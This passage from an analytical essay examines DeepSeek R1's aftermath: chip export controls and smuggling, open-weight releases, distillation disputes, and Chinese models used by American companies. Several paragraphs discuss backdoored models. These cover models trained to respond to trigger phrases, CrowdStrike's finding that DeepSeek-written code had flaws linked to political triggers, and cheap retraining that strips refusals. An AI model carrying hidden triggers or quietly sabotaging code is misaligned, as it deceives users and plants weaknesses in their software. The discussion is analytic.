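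This is a good defence of the idea of controls but not of how the government ran them. Allen saw some merit in the claim that the controls had failed to restrain China's AI sector, but he rejected the claim that DeepSeek had shown that large numbers of advanced chips were unnecessary. Xu thought the controls had worked "reasonably well", since Chinese labs would have gone much further without them. Tarun Chhabra, a former Biden White House official, later made the same argument in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*. The argument is plausible, but nobody can observe what China would have built with unlimited chips.

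### What efficiency does to a lead

Heim and Huang distinguished two effects of a more efficient method. The access effect is that smaller companies can reach a given level of ability, and the performance effect is that companies with large clusters can build something better than before. Suppose an American company has 100,000 chips and a Chinese one has 10,000, and both adopt a published method that doubles what each chip can do. The Chinese company can now train a model that used to need 20,000 chips. The American company's effective computing power has also doubled, so it still has ten times as much as the Chinese company.

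Whether this weakens the case for controls depends on which danger they are meant to address. If the United States is worried that China's AI will be better than its own, the ratio matters, and efficiency doesn't change it. If it is worried about one particular ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, efficiency will eventually let companies with few chips build models that have it. Heim and Huang accepted this, and wrote that controls give governments time, which they must use to build defences.

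Marcus doubted that the number of chips would matter so much. He thought the right software might produce intelligence with hundreds of chips, or even dozens, in which case a tenfold advantage would matter little. The largest American companies have kept buying chips as if the number does matter, and DeepSeek may have done the same. Reuters reported in 2026 that, according to a US official, DeepSeek had trained a model on Nvidia's best chip, which it could not legally buy, though one official's claim is weak evidence. If the claim is true, DeepSeek still wanted the most powerful hardware despite its reputation for economy, as Brundage had said it would.

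### How many chips reached China

Patel gave Lex Fridman the fullest estimates of how many chips had reached China. He said Nvidia had legally sold China about a million H20s in 2024, out of four or five million chips in all. He estimated that another 200,000 to 300,000 had reached China illicitly through companies in Singapore, Malaysia, the United States and elsewhere. Some of this smuggling was small-scale. Patel said a contact had sent him a photograph of a man checking in for a first-class flight to China with a boxed server. The server cost about $240,000 in the United States and would sell for $300,000 in China.

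The correction to the H20 figure changes how these two routes compare. At a seventh of an H100 each, a million H20s have the raw computing power of about 143,000 H100s. If the diverted chips were full-strength models, they provided more computing power for training than all the legal H20s. At Patel's ratio of a third, the H20s would have provided slightly more than the diverted chips.

Amodei argued that $1 billion of trade can be hidden but that $10 billion is hard to hide, and Patel agreed that nobody could smuggle $10 billion of chips. Yet Patel's own estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 smuggled chips comes close to that amount. A server usually holds eight chips, so at his price per server each chip cost about $30,000, and the total would have been $6–9 billion.

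The documented cases are much smaller. Allen cited reporting by The Information on eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of deals worth more than $100 million, for a total of at least $800 million. He also described smugglers who copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China onto other machines, so that inspectors would find the numbers they expected.

Renting chips was a larger route and a legal one. Patel said ByteDance, TikTok's owner, had access to more than 500,000 chips, mostly rented from foreign cloud companies. He believed it was Oracle's biggest customer for AI chips and Google's second-biggest. ByteDance mainly used the chips to recommend videos, but it could have trained language models on them.

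In its last days, the Biden administration issued the "diffusion rule", which limited chip sales to many countries and chip rentals to Chinese companies. Patel said these companies could still rent clusters of fewer than 2,000 chips. DeepSeek used slightly more than 2,000 to train V3. Amodei was less worried about rentals than sales, because a cloud company can cut off a customer immediately. The customer still keeps any model it has already trained.

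### Chip policy since R1

Both Amodei and Heim wanted the government to ban the H20. Patel expected it to, and had noticed that Nvidia had cancelled orders for about two million of them. The government imposed the ban in April 2025 through a letter to Nvidia instead of a published rule. Thompson concluded in Stratechery that Nvidia would apparently never be allowed to sell AI chips to China again. In May the Trump administration withdrew the diffusion rule, and in August it let Nvidia sell the H20 in return for 15% of the revenue.

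Trump called the H20 obsolete and said Huawei already made something similar. Heim disagreed on ChinaTalk. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had put Huawei's output for 2025 at 200,000 AI chips, so a million H20s would be five times that. Supporters of selling H20s to China hoped to keep Chinese programmers dependent on Nvidia's software and to take customers from Huawei. Heim replied that Chinese companies were buying from both because they never knew when Washington would cut them off again.

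Huawei's output could also grow quickly. Allen's sources told him that SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, expected to process 50,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025. Wafers are the silicon discs that chips are cut from, and that many would be enough for millions of AI chips a year if SMIC made nothing else, though it also had to make phone and laptop chips. SMIC had obtained some of the American tools it needed from other Chinese companies, which had bought them legally and stockpiled them. This supports Thompson's and Patel's warnings about the long run.

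Thompson also argued for selling on the grounds that China would be less likely to attack Taiwan if it depended on chips made there. Patel had raised the same risk on the Lex Fridman Podcast. Schneider was unconvinced because he thought a Chinese leader deciding on war would rank access to AI chips about twelfth among the considerations, well below the state of the army and the likely American response.

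In December 2025 Trump went further and agreed to let China buy the H200, which has the H100's computing power and more memory. A guest on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* about the decision compared the sales to exporting supercomputers to the Soviet Union in the 1970s. In June 2026 the government restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's newest model. A complaint quoted alongside Schneider's *Emergency Pod* (2026) was that Canadians could not use American models, while loopholes the administration had created let the chips those models depend on go to China.

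On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese firms' renting of advanced chips abroad. Companies will need a licence to send these chips to overseas data centres that serve Chinese customers, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). The department also extended licensing to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil, the Wall Street Journal reported, as quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026). Days earlier, Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in a scandal involving a former executive of Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. Lawmakers were asking whether officials had mishandled an investigation into diverted chips.

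Reports differ on when the rule begins. Inquisitr reported a 90-day delay, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) cited the department for a start date of 19 November. Heim and Huang had asked for time to see what the controls would do, and three years have passed since October 2023. But for most of that period, Chinese companies could legally buy the H20, rent better chips abroad, or both, so the strict controls that Amodei wanted have hardly been tested.

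## Open weights, copying between models and the contest with China

Anyone in the world could download R1, unlike chips, which export controls can stop at a border. DeepSeek released it under the MIT licence, which places almost no limits on users. Lambert explained on the Lex Fridman Podcast that a company could sell products built on R1 without paying DeepSeek, use the model for any purpose, and train other models on its output. Meta's licence for Llama 3 was stricter.

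Lambert still distinguished open weights from open source. His employer, the Allen Institute for AI, reserves "open source" for models whose makers also publish the training data and training code, which DeepSeek had not done. DeepSeek's papers partly made up for this. Lambert found them more useful to other researchers than Meta's Llama 3 paper because they gave more detail about the training.

Fridman raised the fear that R1 would send Americans' data to China. Lambert replied that people can run the weights on a computer with no internet connection. Fridman concluded that the risk comes from whoever hosts the model. People who use R1 through Perplexity, an American search company, are trusting Perplexity with their data rather than DeepSeek. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party later found that DeepSeek passed Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected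 to a designated Chinese military company, according to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*. That finding can only apply to people who use DeepSeek's own service.

Where R1 runs also affects what it will discuss. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, complained on Joe Rogan's podcast that DeepSeek's model would not criticise Xi Jinping and would deny what happened in Tiananmen Square. Xu told ChinaTalk that most of this filtering happened in the software around the model on DeepSeek's website, and that Chinese open models behaved very differently on his own laptop. That was an imperfect test, because the full R1 is far too big for a laptop and he was presumably running something smaller. He also accepted that some of the censorship was in the models themselves. Schneider thought the issue was overblown because hardly anyone asks a chatbot about Tiananmen. Xu expected businesses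 to use these models for jobs like summarising customer-service scripts, and Microsoft had already added R1 to its cloud service.

### Why DeepSeek gave its models away

In Stratechery, Thompson drew on an interview with Liang, DeepSeek's chief executive, to explain why the company released its models openly. Liang argued that secrecy gives a company only a temporary advantage, since it had not stopped others from catching up with OpenAI. He thought his lasting advantage was his staff, and that good engineers enjoy seeing other people build on their work. Asked whether DeepSeek would eventually close its models, as OpenAI and the French company Mistral had done, he said it would not. Thompson also saw a business reason. If many companies can make equally good models, the one with the lowest costs has the advantage, and DeepSeek's costs were very low.

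Xu gave more weight to pride. He described a feeling among Chinese engineers called *kaiyuan qinghuai*, roughly "open-source zeal". They had spent years using free Western software, and about six or seven years earlier many of them began to want Westerners to use theirs. They would fix bugs for foreign users in the middle of the night, partly because they knew how often people abroad dismissed Chinese technology as copied. DeepSeek could act on this feeling because its hedge fund paid for its work. Liang had tried to raise money from venture capitalists, but they did not want to fund a research project with no plan to make a profit.

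Thompson also treated R1 as a rebuke to OpenAI. In 2019 OpenAI had withheld the full version of its model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, and six years later anyone could download a far better model. He accused the company of using warnings about danger to win regulation that would hold back its competitors, and called the 2019 decision futile. But the OpenAI statement he quoted acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce GPT-2. OpenAI wanted to give people more time to discuss the implications, which didn't require keeping such models secret forever.

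Brundage told Schneider that he was an "open-source moderate". He wanted many models to be open, but not every model for all time, and he thought the US government should have a say before someone like Zuckerberg released a model that foreign militaries could use. He did not trust DeepSeek's promise to stay open, because he expected both its employees and the Chinese government to reconsider as its models became more capable. Schneider agreed. He said China's rules tested models mainly on political content, and a model could pass those tests and still help someone turn off a city's lights. Xu pointed out that Beijing had so far been friendly to open source. Its industry ministry wanted two or three famous Chinese projects by 2025, and its foreign minister had offered open-source AI to poorer countries in a speech at the UN.

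Lambert doubted that anyone could stop open models. Even if it cost a hundred times DeepSeek's $5 million, he said, many organisations could afford to build the best open model in the world. He added that if American companies stopped releasing theirs, people would use someone else's, and the United States might be less prepared. Zuckerberg similarly told investors that one open standard would spread around the world and that it should be American. Xu noted that Zuckerberg had used this argument against regulation for years, saying that if Meta were held back, the world would use Chinese products.

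Amodei thought open weights were mostly a "red herring". He told ChinaTalk that 80 to 90% of how much a rival's model mattered to Anthropic as competition depended on its strength, and that he had seen no evidence of customers preferring a model because its weights were open. He said somebody still has to run the model on expensive machines and charge for it, and that companies which begin with open weights often stop when they need to make a profit.

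DeepSeek kept its promise through 2025, publishing the weights of V3.1 in August and V3.2 in December under the same MIT licence. Zuckerberg wavered, writing in July 2025 that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source. OpenAI, by contrast, released two open-weight models called gpt-oss in August, its first open language models since GPT-2. By late 2026 there were signs that Brundage and Amodei might yet be right about China. In a report of 20 November, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) wrote that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Beijing had also reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models.

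### The dangers of releasing weights

Anthropic had tested whether DeepSeek's model would give out information about biological weapons that people could not find on Google or easily in textbooks. Amodei told ChinaTalk that the model did worse than almost any other the company had tested, because it had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever". He did not think the models of early 2025 were dangerous in this way, but said later ones might be within a year or so.

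The result shows that DeepSeek had taken little care, but more care would have given limited protection because anyone with a model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing requests. The House chairmen estimated that doing this to a much stronger Chinese model would cost a few thousand dollars in computing. Amodei was therefore mainly concerned with how powerful a model was. He thought a weak model was harmless whether or not its weights were open, and he did not want China to get a powerful American model through theft or release.

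Patel worried about influence hidden in the weights. He compared it to a back door in Linux software that someone discovered because an operation took half a second too long. (Patel remembered the back door as ten years old, but the attacker had inserted it weeks before its discovery in March 2024.) Weights are much harder to inspect than code. A model's maker could train it to nudge users towards an opinion or to plant weaknesses in the software it writes, and the model could do both without contacting its maker. Influence can also be accidental, as in Patel's example of American models spreading American spelling.

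Patel did not believe DeepSeek had done this. Lambert said Anthropic's research had shown that developers could make a model behave differently in response to certain phrases, but he doubted that anyone was doing so in a real product. A worrying finding came in November 2025, when the security company CrowdStrike linked flaws in code written by DeepSeek's model to political triggers. The House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) cited this research in a letter to Airbnb. The flaws resemble Patel's example of sabotaged software, but they could also be an accidental effect of training a model to avoid political subjects.

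Fridman asked whether competition from DeepSeek would push American companies to lower their safety standards. He compared it to the space race, in which he thought the Soviet Union had put a man in space first because it tolerated more risk. Patel said Anthropic spent months on checks before releasing a model, while DeepSeek's attitude was to "ship". Lambert said the field moves so fast that a model looks less impressive with every month its maker holds it back. He said Amodei hoped companies with high standards would instead lead the others to raise theirs. Patel thought standards needed to rise anyway, because a model that carries out tasks can do more harm than one that only answers questions.

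In 2026 the American company Anthropic held back a model, Mythos Preview, because it judged the model too dangerous for general release. Five months later, in September, an American developer reported that a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu was comparably good at building complete cyber exploits, which are working methods of breaking into computer systems. Soon afterwards an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks, reportedly with a Chinese open-source tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Lambert had said that open models would keep coming, so preparing for them mattered more than trying to prevent them. His prediction has held up well, but Anthropic's caution gained defenders only about five months, which is little time to prepare.

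### Whether DeepSeek copied OpenAI

On 29 January 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI claimed to have evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Training on another model's outputs is known as distillation, and Lambert called it standard practice. In post-training, developers need good answers for their model to imitate, and collecting them from a stronger model is much easier than paying people to write them. Companies that worry about legal trouble use their own larger models, while academic researchers often use OpenAI's.

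Thompson had no proof that DeepSeek had trained on OpenAI's outputs but thought "it would be odd if they didn't". One common piece of evidence was that rival models sometimes identified themselves as ChatGPT. Patel explained that the web is full of ChatGPT's answers, so a model can pick up the habit without its makers using OpenAI's service. Lambert said his institute's models also named OpenAI as their maker unless told otherwise. But his institute had trained on OpenAI's outputs, so his example fits the accusation and Patel's explanation equally well.

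The accusation that DeepSeek copied from OpenAI's models is more plausible for V3's ordinary answers than for R1's reasoning. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users, and Amodei said companies do this partly because it makes distillation much harder, though people can sometimes trick a model into revealing it. R1-Zero had also learned to reason without worked examples in its post-training. When *Nature* reviewed the R1 paper in 2025, DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, but accepted that the base model was trained on AI-written text from the web.

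Lambert thought that even if OpenAI was right, distillation might break a contract but nobody would go to jail for it. OpenAI's terms of service forbid customers to use its outputs to build a competitor, though it is unclear who counts as one. The terms are a contract with the account holder, and OpenAI can close the account of anyone who breaks them. If a customer posts ChatGPT's answers online and another company trains on them, that company never agreed to the terms. A licence instead sets conditions on how people may use something once they have it. R1's licence explicitly allowed distillation, and within days developers were training Llama models on R1's outputs.

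OpenAI's complaint also drew ridicule because the company had trained its own models on other people's writing without permission. Every's *DeepSeek's Big Week* described many authors and social media users pointing this out. Patel asked why it should be unethical to train on a model's outputs when it was acceptable to train on the internet. Lambert suspected OpenAI of trying to "shift the narrative". The charge of hypocrisy weakens OpenAI's moral case but doesn't resolve the commercial problem Thompson described. If rivals can learn cheaply from the best models, the companies that build those models pay for all the progress, and everyone else benefits without paying.

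Politicians made stronger accusations than OpenAI did. Lutnick said at his confirmation hearing that DeepSeek had stolen American intellectual property and broken in to get it. But distillation requires only an account, and Patel said Chinese companies could get access to American models very easily.

The allegations became more serious in 2026. OpenAI released a memo in February accusing DeepSeek of stealing its intellectual property to train models, according to FDD's *United States House Select Committee on Strategic Competition*. In April the White House alleged that China was running industrial-scale distillation campaigns, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Opens Inquiry Into Chinese AI and Data Security Concerns*. The House chairmen wrote in November that federal investigations had found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American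 models. Fake accounts go well beyond the grey area Lambert had described, because they suggest the developers knew American companies would refuse them. However, these findings come from American companies and officials with a stake in the dispute, and they do not establish how much R1 relied on OpenAI's models.

### What R1 showed about China

Several commentators called R1 a "Sputnik moment", after the satellite with which the Soviet Union shocked the United States in 1957. Thompson rejected the label because American companies could read DeepSeek's papers and use its methods. In *The World Discovers DeepSeek*, Sharp summed up the argument by saying it was as if the Russians had reached space and then published instructions. Sharp still thought the shock was a healthy corrective to American complacency, and Donald Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" while welcoming the prospect of cheaper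 AI. Thompson's objection is sound as far as the methods go, but Sputnik also frightened Americans because it showed what their rival could do, and DeepSeek's openness did not change what R1 showed about China's abilities. Amodei said that three to five American companies had been able to build models at or near the frontier, and that one Chinese company now could too.

Xu called DeepSeek unusual for China because of how it worked as well as how it was funded. It had about 150 engineers, preferred people with only a few years' experience, and set no performance targets. A researcher with an idea in the middle of the night could get chips to test it almost at once. Schneider contrasted this with China's chip industry, which had caught up by hiring veterans from Taiwan and South Korea. He and Xu thought experience helps a company copy something that already exists but is less useful when nobody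 knows what will work next.

The reaction inside China, which Schneider also discussed on *Hard Fork*, was more nationalistic than DeepSeek's early statements. He told Xu that Liang talked about benefiting humanity in 2023, but by July 2024 about proving that Chinese engineers could innovate. The creator of the hit Chinese video game *Black Myth: Wukong* went further and said DeepSeek could shape China's destiny.

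Patel was not convinced that China's leaders had made AI a top priority. Liang had only just met the premier and had not met Xi. But Patel saw a sign of change in a new trillion-yuan support package, which he valued at $160 billion and compared to one year's combined spending by Microsoft, Meta and Google. He overstated the package, since a trillion yuan was worth just under $140 billion and the Bank of China had promised the money over five years.

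Beijing may have been undecided about open-source AI then, but it now supports it. The House chairmen wrote that China's State Council has ordered an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence" to be built, and that state funds and subsidised computing help the leading developers bear heavy losses. Xu was right that DeepSeek was an odd company, but more conventional Chinese companies have also made strong open models. When Lambert returned to Fridman's podcast in early 2026, he thought DeepSeek was losing its place as China's leading maker of open models to Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot AI.

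Chinese companies have stayed fairly close behind the Americans. Mahmood (2026), testifying to the House China committee, cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. R1 came out only four months after the first version of o1, so it made the gap look slightly smaller than it usually was.

### Chinese models in American companies

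The chairmen's report of November 2026 used three American companies as examples: Airbnb, the food-delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. None of the models that reporters singled out came from DeepSeek. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Tolomia's *House lawmakers are pressing DoorDash to explain its use* (2026) reports that DoorDash has used Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid any Chinese developer.

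This is close to what Xu predicted in January 2025, when he said open models would do best in ordinary business jobs such as customer service. It counts against Amodei's view that openness hardly mattered to customers. Price and quality were important, but the chairmen conceded in their letter to DoorDash that companies also chose these models because they could customise them more. Airbnb could adapt Qwen and keep it on American servers because Alibaba had published the weights. Three companies are too few to show how common this is, and the chairmen admitted that much of the use is hard to track.

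They compared the trend to the spread of Huawei's telephone equipment, which Congress eventually spent $5 billion to help remove from American networks. A model is harder to trace than a radio mast because a company can download it, alter it, rename it and build it into another product. But the comparison overstates China's hold over users of its models. Beijing cannot take back weights that Airbnb already has, though it can restrict future models, and a company that runs the weights on American servers does not depend on a Chinese supplier to keep them working. The greater risks are undiscovered flaws and the cost of switching if the next version is closed.

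Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the chairmen made 12 recommendations. These include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive jobs in critical infrastructure, and creating an American programme to build open-weight models. The chairmen found that, 15 months after OpenAI released gpt-oss, the United States still had no competitive alternative at the price and performance customers wanted. *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026) reported that a bill to promote American open models had already advanced in September. Its supporters are making the same argument that Zuckerberg made to his investors the week R1 became famous.
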